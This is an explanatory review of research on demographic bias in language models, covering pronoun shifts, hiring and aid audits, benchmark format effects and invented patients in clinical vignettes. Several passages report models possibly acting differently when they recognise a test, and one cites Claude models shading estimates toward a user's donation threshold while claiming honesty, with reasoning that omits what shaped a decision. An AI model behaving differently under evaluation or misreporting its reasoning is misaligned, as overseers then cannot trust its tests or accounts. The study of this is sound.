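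They used four kinds of task. In completion, the model continues a text that begins "There is a person with long hair." In association, it gives the word that an attribute brings to mind. In multiple choice it picks the next word from a list, and in sentence completion it picks a whole sentence. These are shortened versions of the association prompts:

| | No instruction | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
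| Gender not mentioned | "The word that immediately comes to mind … is" | "What word immediately comes to mind …?" |
| Gender mentioned | "The gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind … is" | "What gendered pronoun immediately comes to mind …?" |

Tasks with a list of options need an instruction, so the effect of adding one could be measured only on the completion and association tasks. The six models were Phi-3-small, Mistral-small, Llama 3.1 8B, Vicuna 13B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. All are open, so the researchers could read the probability of each pronoun directly.

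Their score for the shift between two versions of a prompt is:

Shift = ½ Σ |P₁(g) − P₂(g)|

Here g is "he", "she" or "they", and P₁ and P₂ are its shares under the two wordings. This is the total variation distance again, but it compares a model with itself instead of with a population. Suppose the shares are 70% "he", 20% "she" and 10% "they" under one wording, and 30%, 20% and 50% under the other. The shift is 0.4, because 40% of the probability moved from "he" to "they". The score doesn't show which wording gives the fairer result.

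For most of the models, the average shift was about 0.5. Gao and Kreiss describe this as the model changing its pronoun in roughly half of the cases, but that's accurate only if the model gave one pronoun nearly all the probability each time. A drop in the probability of "he" from 75% to 25% is also a shift of 0.5.

Mentioning gender had the larger effect, with average shifts of about 0.6 in most models. Adding an instruction had a smaller effect, though in some models it ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the physical attribute. Llama 3.1 8B was the only clear exception, as it barely reacted to the mention of gender.

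The shifts mostly went in the same direction. Under test-like wording, "they" became more likely and "he" less likely, while the change for "she" varied between models. A model might write "they" first and reveal the person's gender later, so the researchers searched the rest of those answers for words such as "woman" and "father" and found a gender stated in only 1.5% of them.

### Probabilities and forced choices

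Gao and Kreiss also had the models write ten answers per prompt and counted the pronouns. The counts shifted more than the probabilities did. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 55% and "they" 45%, and a small edit to the prompt reverses them. Each probability shifts by only 0.1, but a model that always picks the most likely word would switch from always writing "he" to always writing "they", a shift of 1. The models in the study chose words with some randomness, which reduces this effect.

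Small samples inflate this score, as they do the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If two pronouns are equally likely and each prompt gets ten answers, two identical prompts would differ by about 0.18 on average. Using the model's probabilities instead of sampled answers avoids this problem, but users see only the words the model picks, so an auditor who cares about what people read still has to count those words.

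### Small edits to earlier tests

The researchers then edited two published bias tests. They added the words "while inferring the described person's gender" to a completion test from 2024. This reduced all three of the test's bias scores in all four models they tried. The other test, P-AT, has questions such as whether women or men prefer studying a subject. They put the label "Gender Bias Test:" in front of each question and gave the questions to four sizes of Flan-T5, an older Google model. The table shows two sets of questions, and a score of 0 means no bias on average.

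| Model | Set 7, original | Set 7, labelled | Set 8, original | Set 8, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-base | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.42 | −0.10 | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

All eight scores moved towards zero, and the two for Flan-T5-large changed sign. The answers also became less varied in every case. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models giving the same answer to most questions, which would hide a stereotype without making them fairer.

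### Does a shift mean the model recognised a test?

A simpler explanation for many of the shifts is that mentioning gender changed the task. Most sensible answers to "the word that comes to mind" for a bald person aren't pronouns, and a request for a "gendered pronoun" rules them out. When the association prompt had no instruction, between 61% and 100% of each model's written answers weren't pronouns, whether or not the prompt mentioned gender. In those cases, the probabilities for "he", "she" and "they" are for words the model would seldom have written.

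The multiple-choice task has another problem. In the prompts printed in the paper's appendix, the options were "He", "The", "That", "Rabbit" and "She" when the prompt didn't mention gender, but "They" replaced "She" when it did. If the researchers used the prompts as printed, this difference alone could have made "they" more common.

A change of task doesn't explain all of the results. A model that took the words "gendered pronoun" literally should have used "they" less, since "they" doesn't indicate a gender. The overall shift towards "they" fits better with models having learned that neutral answers are safe when gender comes up. But Gao and Kreiss combine the four tasks when they report the direction of the shift, so it's unclear whether responses to the association prompts shifted that way.

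The "Gender Bias Test:" label is better evidence, because the question already mentioned women and men and its wording stayed the same. But a label that mentions bias could also work as a hint to avoid it, much as "be fair" would. To check whether a model is reacting to the test or to the hint, a researcher could try labels such as "Vocabulary test:", which mentions a test but not gender bias, or "Avoid gender bias:", which gives the hint without mentioning a test.

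Gao and Kreiss use "testing mode" for a change in behaviour and say they don't mean a distinct state inside the model. They also don't claim evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. They favour the explanation that bias tests in the training data look different from other text, so a model that has learned what usually follows each kind of text will respond differently. They compare this with image models that identify a bird by the water behind it. They suspect that later training, which rewards socially desirable answers, strengthens the effect, but their experiment doesn't test this.

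The cause may not matter much to an auditor. If adding a few words to a prompt makes "he" much less common, the result is a poor guide to stories written without those words, whether or not the model recognised a test. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If particular words are responsible, removing them should be enough, but a model that recognises tests might still do so from other clues.

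One way to test for recognition is to keep the prompt the same and change the model's internal activity. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) did this with three models that write out their reasoning. For one of them, QwQ, the measured rate of evaluation awareness on a set of test prompts was normally 17.7%, and the researchers could lower it to 0.8% or raise it to 57.9%. Applying the same method to story requests would show whether awareness affects who appears in the stories, without differences in wording confounding the result.

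### Mentioning gender in an ordinary request

Gao and Kreiss studied pronouns after a single sentence, not in a full story. Zheng and colleagues tested something closer to story writing in an appendix to their benchmark study. They asked six models to create characters who were nurses, engineers or chief executives in four places, including the United States and Brazil. Some prompts didn't ask for any demographic details, some required the model to state the character's gender, and some required gender, race, religion and sexual orientation. They ran the prompts in random order and requested 180 characters from each model for each version. The table shows the average share of women.

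| Model | Nothing required | Gender required | All four required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88% | 100% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79% | 48% | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 57% | 79% | 86% |

When the prompt required models to state a character's gender, Gemini's share of women fell by 31 percentage points and Qwen's rose by 22. An auditor who used only that prompt would conclude that Gemini was close to an even split, although nearly four-fifths of its characters were women when the prompt didn't require a gender. Three of the other models' shares could hardly have risen because they were already above 95%. The figures for Qwen are less reliable because the researchers accessed it through two services, and the mix differed between the versions of the prompt.

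These prompts don't look much like bias tests. They don't mention fairness, stereotypes or diversity, and a designer who needs a user profile might well ask for the person's gender. The results therefore support the simpler explanation that mentioning gender can change who appears without the model detecting a test. They also show that the change can be in either direction, unlike the fairly consistent move towards "they" in the older models.

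We also need to know how much an unrelated change of wording would matter, which Gao and Kreiss didn't measure. Zheng and colleagues did a preliminary check on one DeepSeek model. Replacing a neutral prompt with one that asked for realism changed the distribution by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.023, while asking for gender explicitly changed it by 0.090. Mentioning gender seems to have had a much larger effect than ordinary rewording, at least in this model.

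### Very little of this evidence concerns race

Gao and Kreiss measured only pronouns, which don't indicate race. Zheng and colleagues asked for race in some prompts, but they couldn't compare the answers with those from open prompts, because answers to open prompts almost never state a race. Their comparison of prompts asking for race alone with prompts asking for all four attributes doesn't help, because both mention race.

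In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) used first names to study race. They had six models fill gaps in sentences by choosing between two names, and collected 300,000 answers. The choice depended heavily on the sentence. Gender had the largest effect on which name the models preferred and race had the smallest, with age and the name's popularity in between. All the prompts were fill-in-the-blank questions, so the study doesn't show whether the models' choices change when a prompt looks more or less like a test.

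There appears to be no published experiment that makes a prompt look more like a bias test and then measures the race of the people in the text. The characters in Zheng and colleagues' study have names, so a researcher could run one by comparing the names that models choose when the prompt asks for race and when it doesn't. Names are an imperfect guide to race, but the errors would affect both sets of characters in much the same way.

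Until someone does this, it is hard to know how much the form affected racial counts such as those in the persona audit by van der Linden and colleagues. The form is unlikely to be the only reason some groups were scarce, since minority groups were also scarce in Shieh and colleagues' neutral stories, where the prompts didn't mention race.

### Do benchmark scores carry over to ordinary writing?

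Even if a benchmark score were stable, it might not predict what a model writes in a story. Lum and colleagues tested this for gender and occupation. Their standard benchmark gives the model an occupation and the word "is", as in "accountant is", and compares the probabilities of male and female words coming next. They compared the results with three kinds of longer text:

- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have that occupation
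- a short profile of a person in that occupation who uses an AI product
- a simple paragraph about such a person for someone learning English

They used 40 occupations, half mostly male and half mostly female, and generated at least 30 texts per occupation for each task. Each text counted as male or female according to most of its pronouns. They then calculated three scores, where m and f are the male and female shares for an occupation, s and a are the shares that fit and contradict the stereotype, and the average is over occupations:

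Neutrality = average of |m − f|

Skew = average of (m − f)

Stereotype = average of (s − a)

Neutrality is twice the total variation distance from an even split. A model that always follows the stereotype gets the worst possible neutrality score, 1, but its skew is 0 because the stereotypically male and female occupations cancel out.

The study covered nine models, but GPT-4 and Mixtral didn't provide the probabilities the benchmark needs. That left three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. Lum and colleagues ranked these seven models by the benchmark and by each writing task, then measured how well the rankings agreed using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relationship.

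| Writing task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Choosing the least biased of the seven models by the benchmark would have given the wrong model in all nine comparisons, when choosing at random would have given the right one about once.

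The study covered only seven models, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship. With so few, a rank correlation would have to be almost 0.8 to be statistically significant. The results do show that nobody should assume the benchmark can substitute for the writing tasks, which is essentially what Lum and colleagues conclude. When they repeated the Llama 2 tests with ten versions of each prompt, the benchmark scores varied more between versions than the scores for any writing task did, and the benchmark still predicted the writing poorly.

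Results on one writing task didn't predict results on another either. The average rank correlations between tasks, this time with all nine models, were between 0.04 and 0.18. Testing a model on bedtime stories instead of the benchmark therefore wouldn't have reliably shown how it writes English exercises. Lum and colleagues say that a teacher who cares about gender balance should test the model on the exact task she has in mind, and that their own tasks haven't been validated for that purpose. The models are several generations old, so current ones could behave more consistently.

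*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) found a similar lack of consistency in a broader range of uses. The study tested eight models in nine areas and gave more weight to areas where bias could do more harm. Models that reason before answering did better in medical decision support but worse in education, so a good result in a clinic wouldn't justify using the same model in a school.

### How much does the format matter?

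Gao and Kreiss changed what a prompt was about, at least slightly, but *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested changes that should have been irrelevant. It used two sets of fairness questions: the benchmark by Wang and colleagues on real group differences, and BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. BBQ asks about people from different groups, sometimes without enough context to answer. Lum and colleagues note that Google and Anthropic have both cited lower BBQ scores as evidence that a new model was less biased.

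Tang and colleagues presented the answer options in 11 ways, such as with letters, numbers or bullet points, and had the model give either its answer or its reasoning first, for a total of 22 formats. They ran each format five times on 11 open models. For each model and question category, they calculated how much of the variation in the score came from the format. The median share was 54% and 61% for the two BBQ scores, and 91% and 85% for the two scores on the other benchmark.

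Each percentage covers one model and one category, so the only variation besides format is the randomness between repeated runs. Changing the format usually matters more than rerunning the same test, but these results don't show whether it matters more than the choice of model. With 22 formats and five runs of each, even formats that made no difference would account for about 19% of the variation on average. Most of the effects were still statistically significant.

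Absolute changes in bias scores are more informative than ratios. On BBQ's questions about race and ethnicity with full context, GLM 4.7 Flash scored between 0.008 and 0.109 depending on the format, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 is fairest, so an auditor might report almost no bias or a modest amount. Tang and colleagues also report that one of this model's scores varied by a factor of 57, but the score went from 0.122 to −0.002, and dividing by a number so close to zero exaggerates the change. The reversals of direction in the published table for this model also overstate the change, because each compares a clear bias with a score of almost zero.

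Changes of this size can still affect which model looks best. In Tang and colleagues' four plotted examples, models often moved between the top and bottom of the ranking as the format changed. Bullet points have nothing to do with fairness, so this is another reason not to assume that every shift in a bias score means the model has recognised a test.

Tang and colleagues propose watching models in conversation instead. They have two copies of a model discuss a benchmark question, tell one copy that it is, say, a Black physician, and measure how often each copy adopts the other's answer. Some models kept their answer more often when told they were Black, older or female than when told they were White, young or male, and this pattern appeared with questions from three benchmarks. But they used a single format for all 8 million conversations, so they haven't shown that the new method is less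 sensitive to format than the old one. The conversations also assign an identity to the model, so they don't show whom it would write about if the prompt left the choice open.

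## Do models' decisions about people shift when they recognise a test?

Without an experiment on the race of invented characters, the closest controlled evidence comes from studies of decisions. A model judges applications for jobs, loans or charitable aid, and researchers change the applicant's name to signal a different race or gender. Social scientists call this method a correspondence audit and have long used it to test employers by sending them fictitious applications.

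An audit that varies names can show whether a name affects a model's decisions more or less when the comparison between groups is obvious, though it measures how the model treats people rather than how groups appear in its outputs.

A shift in a model's decisions could be a framing effect or a recognition effect. A framing effect is any change in output that comes from making a prompt look more or less like a test. A recognition effect is narrower, because the output changes only if the model has identified the prompt as a test. For example, a model that gives equal scores to two applications that are identical except for the names may have recognised a bias test, or it may have learned to give matching applications matching scores without identifying the test.

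Gao and Kreiss note a similar problem in psychology experiments, where participants sometimes guess what a study is about and adjust their behaviour. To demonstrate a recognition effect, researchers would have to show that the model recognises the test, that its output changes, and that the recognition causes the change.

### Adding an employer's details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied whether models that seem fair in a simple hiring test stay fair in a more realistic one. They took 111 real information technology résumés, added names that signalled a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

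In the simple version, the warnings kept the racial gap in interview rates to about 2% or less. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2% to 11%. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6% to 9%. The largest gap, averaged over the four warnings, was 12%.

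Every gap favoured either Black candidates over White ones or women over men. Phrases in Meta's description such as "people from all backgrounds" might have encouraged this, but the gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers removed those phrases.

Karvonen and Marks don't report measuring whether the models recognised a test. Test recognition could explain these results if the simple prompts looked like bias tests and the realistic ones didn't, but parts of the pattern don't fit that explanation well. The realistic prompts still contained the warnings against bias, which are a strong clue that a prompt is a test. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering also removed the gap, although this doesn't make a prompt look any more like a test. The gap came back when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

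A stricter cut-off changes the task because it changes which résumés are close decisions, and a slight preference can only flip a close decision. The company's details could have had a similar effect by changing the criteria the model applied to candidates.

The models' written reasoning did not help identify the cause. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in *Value Leakage*. They asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, with the user promising to donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Claude models often adjusted their estimates to land on that side while insisting they were being honest. If reasoning can omit or deny what influenced an answer,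 it can also omit the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

### Obvious and disguised comparisons

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) varied how visible the test was. It gave 14 models requests for help with medical costs, rent or education, under names that signalled one of four racial groups and one of two genders. The models rated a single request from 1 to 5, ranked several requests by priority, or divided $10,000 among them.

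The direction of the bias depended on the task, though the evidence for this comes mainly from two very small differences between Asian and White claimants. When rating single requests, the models gave Asian claimants 0.05 points more than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Black claimants 0.09 more. When ranking requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions below White ones. Hispanic claimants ranked 0.044 positions lower than White ones, which could be due to chance, and Black claimants ranked level with them.

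For the tasks with several requests, Lukk compared transparent and disguised bundles. In a transparent bundle, the requests are identical except for the names. In a disguised bundle, each person has a different problem, so no single prompt looks like a comparison between groups. Across many disguised bundles, each group appears with each problem equally often, which lets the researcher estimate the effect of the names.

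| Dividing $10,000 | Transparent | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Race: bundles split equally (median model) | 100% | 2% |
| Gender: bundles split equally (median model) | 100% | 28% |
| Race: average gap | $36 | $121 |
| Gender: average gap | $25 | $102 |

An equal split among four people is $2,500 each, so the racial gap in the disguised test is about 5% of that. The reason for a person's need mattered much more. Claimants in trouble through no fault of their own, such as laid-off workers, received $469 more on average than those whose own choices had caused the problem.

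Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may detect an audit and give the socially desirable answer. They may respond to the prompt's similarity to bias tests in their training data, without working out what the prompt is for. Or they may split the money equally because that is the right answer when only the names differ.

Lukk supports the first two by noting that models almost never split the money equally when a transparent bundle varied the reason for the need instead of the names. But unlike a name, the reason for a need is relevant to who should get help. A fairer comparison would vary something irrelevant that is unrelated to race or gender, such as a hobby.

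The dollar figures probably also exaggerate the effect of the disguise. They are averages of absolute differences, so chance variation in either direction makes them larger. Equal splits have no such variation, but people with different problems receive different amounts, and the balanced design may not cancel all of that variation. The ranking gap for Asian claimants is a signed difference, so it is less affected. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, calculated from Lukk's published data that this gap was 0.050 positions in transparent bundles and 0.075 in disguised ones. It grew by half, while the dollar figures more than tripled.

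### A larger audit of newer models

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each area, they paired each of 12 invented applications or patient descriptions with 40 names. The models rated single cases, made yes-or-no decisions about them, or ranked four at a time.

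The main analysis made 36 comparisons: in each area and format, the researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men. Even if names made no difference, about two of these comparisons would be statistically significant by chance at the usual threshold. The researchers therefore corrected for multiple comparisons, and none of the 36 was significant after the correction.

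It is still plausible that models slightly favour Black applicants when they judge applicants one at a time. When models rated single applications, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White ones in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending. Both differences would have been significant without the correction. They are about half the size of Lukk's and go in the same direction as the interview decisions in Karvonen and Marks.

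The yes-or-no hiring decisions showed almost no racial gap (−0.2 percentage points). But these prompts were minimal and named no employer, so they resemble the simple version of the earlier hiring test, which also found a very small gap. The audit doesn't show whether adding details about a company would still produce a gap in newer models.

To find out how small a bias their method could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and reran the analysis. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were close, at 0.08 and 0.03, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. So the method would catch a large bias in triage, but could easily miss one as small as the 0.067 positions in Lukk's rankings.

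The researchers then collected 3,000 more hiring rankings to get a more precise estimate. Black applicants ranked 0.008 positions above White ones, and the data ruled out a penalty of more than 0.052 positions. This is strong evidence about Black applicants, but Lukk had found no ranking penalty for them. The published penalty was for Asian claimants, and the extra data don't rule it out. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran the original aid requests on their five models, Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions below White ones, almost exactly the published figure, though the estimate was too uncertain to exclude zero.

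An application's place in the list seemed to matter at least as much as the name on it. The first of four applicants gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic difference in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but the data are insufficient to tell which effect is larger.

The study also shows how easily an audit can produce a false framing effect. Under one rewording of the hiring prompt, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White ones. The researchers found that their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications in that part of the study. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the new wording on the racial gap shrank to 0.01 points.

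### Why ties don't reveal a hidden preference

Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking prompts let models give applicants equal ranks, because a model that has to order identical applications can only do so arbitrarily and will tend to follow their order in the list. They used four kinds of bundle and later asked the models what each request was for, first with a list of possible answers and then in their own words.

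| The four applications | Bundles tied | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness test, in own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, with names from four racial groups | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood, with names from one group | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different in quality, with names from four racial groups (disguised) | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different in quality, with names from one group (placebo) | 0% | 74% | 5% |

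In the placebo bundles, all the names signal the same race and gender, but the researchers divide them into made-up groups and analyse them as if the groups were real. Any difference between the groups must be a false alarm, so the placebos show how often the method produces one.

The hobby bundles provide a control that the aid study lacked. The models tied the applications every time, whether only the names or only the hobbies differed. The simplest explanation is that they give equal ranks to equally good applications. If they had tied the applications only when the names differed, that would have suggested special caution about race.

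This doesn't prove that the models have no racial preference. A model that is indifferent to race would tie four identical applications, but so would one that favours White applicants except when it notices a test. We can't distinguish the two from this study, because every set of identical applications was recognisable as a test. That includes the hobby bundles, which the models called fairness tests just as often as the bundles that varied race.

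To separate the effect of test framing from the effect of identical applications, a researcher could label some disguised bundles as a bias test and leave others unlabelled. The applications would still differ in quality, so the models would have to rank them, and the rankings could reveal a preference. If a racial gap appeared only without the label, the framing would explain it, since the applications weren't identical.

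### How often do models recognise a test?

Vohra and Ravikiran found that whether models seemed to recognise a test depended heavily on how they were asked. The researchers opened a new session, showed the model its earlier request and offered five possible purposes, including routine processing of applications and a test of fairness or demographic bias. The models chose the fairness test for 70% of the disguised bundles, but also for 74% of the placebos, which don't compare demographic groups. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence that the disguise failed.

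When the models described the purpose in their own words, only 2% of the answers about disguised bundles mentioned fairness or bias. Including the right answer in a list seems to have suggested it. The researchers treat the 70% from the list as an upper limit and the 2% from open answers as a lower one.

When choosing from the list, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 called every disguised bundle a fairness test, while Qwen3.5 did so for a third. Gemini also chose that answer for 96% of single applications, compared with 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the models answered in their own words, they never described a single application as a fairness test. The models gave all these answers after the decision, in a separate session, so the answers may not reflect anything the model detected while judging the applicants.

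Research on evaluation awareness in general has the same difficulty. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked up to five questions about each. A typical question is whether the conversation came from a benchmark or a deployed product. A transcript's score is the share of answers that classify it as a test.

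The results are reported as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

Here too, GPT-5.4's answers depended on the wording of the question. On a coding benchmark and a benchmark of professional tasks, it almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind the request. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it answered "test" for more than 89% of them. Li and colleagues found that no single set of questions works well for every model, so they chose a separate set for each.

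These scores show what models can detect when asked, but not how often they think about being tested unprompted. The best information on that comes from system cards, the technical reports that companies publish with new models. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is significantly more likely than earlier models to say that it is being tested. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the rates of evaluation awareness as significant and adds that the model doesn't always put it into words. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

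Published rates of test recognition vary widely. *The Evaluation Differential*, a 2026 paper on how test recognition affects safety claims, cites a rate of roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. The tests were different, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. Both figures also come from safety evaluations, which often put a model in a dramatic situation, so they may be a poor guide to whether a model would recognise a request for a story about a nurse as a test.

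The companies themselves treat test recognition as a reason for caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider that absence together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

### Does recognition cause the change?

There is strong evidence that current models recognise a fairness test when it consists of identical applications, but little sign that they spontaneously recognise a disguised one. There is also good evidence that framing changes outputs, including pronouns, interview decisions and how money is divided. However, the edits behind these changes usually altered the task as well, and none of the three decision studies isolates the effect of recognising a test.

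Some researchers look for the cause inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of any of six models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (June 2026) reports that harmful requests succeeded more often when this kind of signal was pushed towards "evaluation" and less often when it was pushed towards "deployment", while random changes had no effect. The signal therefore seems to influence behaviour, but in the opposite direction from what we'd expect if models behaved better during tests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns that such an edit may also directly alter the model's tendency to refuse, so if awareness and behaviour change together, the edit could have caused both.

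Recognising a test can change the behaviour of a model that researchers have built to respond that way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, from November 2026, uses one that produces a particular marker more often when told in its instructions that it is being evaluated. Telling it that the scenario is not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero. The model is useful for checking methods of detecting awareness, but it doesn't show that ordinary models behave in the same way.

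Other work suggests that recognising a test often makes little difference. According to the summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

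Vohra and Ravikiran's one result on this question comes from rerunning the hiring ratings for two models with reasoning switched on. The advantage for Black applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, but the models called the request a fairness test about as often with reasoning (62%) as without (64%). If the drop is real, something other than greater recognition caused it. But the rerun was exploratory and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, so the drop could be chance.

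Even a clear recognition effect on decisions might not carry over to invented characters. A model that spots a test involving two identical applications can treat them equally, which is the obvious fair answer, but a request for a story about a nurse has no such answer. A model that suspected a test might make the nurse a man or a member of a minority, or leave out the nurse's race and gender, and each choice would change an auditor's count differently.

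## Whom do models portray as patients?

Asking a model to invent a patient comes closer to having a right answer than asking it for a story about a nurse, because researchers know roughly who gets most common diseases. An auditor can therefore compare the model's patients with real ones.

These patients usually appear in clinical vignettes, short written cases that give a patient's symptoms and medical history, and often their age, gender and race. Medical students discuss vignettes in class and answer exam questions that open with them, and longer versions serve as scripts for simulated consultations. Good vignettes take experts a long time to write, so teachers have started using models to draft them. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviews 72 studies of this practice, 67 of them published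 since the start of 2024. The models wrote case-based multiple-choice questions in 28 studies, vignettes in 22 and simulation scenarios in 18. Of the 62 studies that evaluated the results, only eight looked for bias.

### Rates and shares

Auditors usually compare the demographics of the patients a model invents with those of real patients who have the same disease. Suppose 60% of a model's invented HIV patients are Black, while the share among American HIV patients is 40%, according to studies. The misrepresentation is then 60 − 40 = +20 percentage points.

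The word "prevalence" can be confusing here because it may mean how common a disease is within a group or the group's share of all patients. Suppose a disease is three times as common among Black Americans as among everyone else, and 12% of the population is Black. Black people would then make up 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.88), or 29%, of the patients, which is still a minority. Vignettes should be compared with the share of patients, which a writer who knows only that the rate is higher can easily misjudge.

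### What GPT-4 wrote

Most later studies follow the method of Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*. They chose 18 diagnoses. Some affect all groups about equally, some have known biological links to race or gender, and others have real or perceived links to geography or poverty. For each diagnosis, they ran ten differently worded prompts 100 times each, which gave 1,000 patients. The prompts asked for the patient's demographic information, as doctors normally do when presenting a case, but let GPT-4 choose it.

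GPT-4 exaggerated real differences in who gets certain diseases. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry. Of GPT-4's 1,000 sarcoidosis patients, 966 were Black, 835 were women and 810 were Black women. Among vignettes that gave a gender, women were also 97% of the rheumatoid arthritis patients and 96% of the multiple sclerosis patients. For diseases that affect men and women about equally, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, GPT-4 wrote mostly about men. It generally underrepresented Hispanic and Asian patients, but overrepresented them in hepatitis B and tuberculosis.

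Zack and colleagues tried two kinds of instruction to correct the demographics of the patients GPT-4 portrayed. Asking the model to consider the demographics of the disease made little difference. Asking it to avoid bias produced too many women and too many Black patients for every disease. For a disease like sarcoidosis, the second instruction moved the patient mix further from the real one.

They also tested GPT-4's decisions, using 19 teaching cases from NEJM Healer, a training tool for doctors. They changed only the patient's race or gender and ran each version 25 times. In seven of the 19 cases, the change significantly affected how highly GPT-4 ranked the experts' top diagnosis. In one case, the correct diagnosis for a sexually active teenager with a sore throat was infectious mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked it first for every White patient, but for only 42 of 50 Black men, 32 of 50 Hispanic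 men and 32 of 50 Asian men. For the other men, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first.

Across the 19 cases, GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging such as CT scans 9% less often for Black patients than for White ones. In a separate heart case, it rated a stress test as highly important for 71% of men and 58% of women. But it rated White men as the most likely to be exaggerating their pain, and no group consistently got worse diagnoses.

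### Do reasoning models do better?

Models that reason before they answer might be more likely to detect a stereotype. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the first part of the GPT-4 study with two such models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. It used the same 18 conditions and again ran ten prompts 100 times each for every condition and model, producing 36,000 vignettes in total. The prompts specified a US population.

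The table gives the median misrepresentation across the 18 conditions in percentage points, with the range in brackets.

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

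The racial medians don't cancel out, because the median condition can differ between groups. Docking and colleagues treated a gap of more than 20 points as large enough to matter in practice. By that standard, o3-mini misrepresented at least one racial group in 14 of the 18 conditions and DeepSeek-R1 in 16. For gender, the figures were 10 and 12. Both models exaggerated the share of whichever gender was in the majority.

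Racial distributions also differed significantly from the real ones in all 18 conditions. But with 1,000 vignettes per condition, a test will detect gaps far too small to matter, so the gap sizes in the table are better evidence than statistical significance.

Fewer than 0.1% of the vignette pairs that the researchers compared had nearly the same wording, so a teacher could read a varied set of cases and still find that the patients had much the same demographics.

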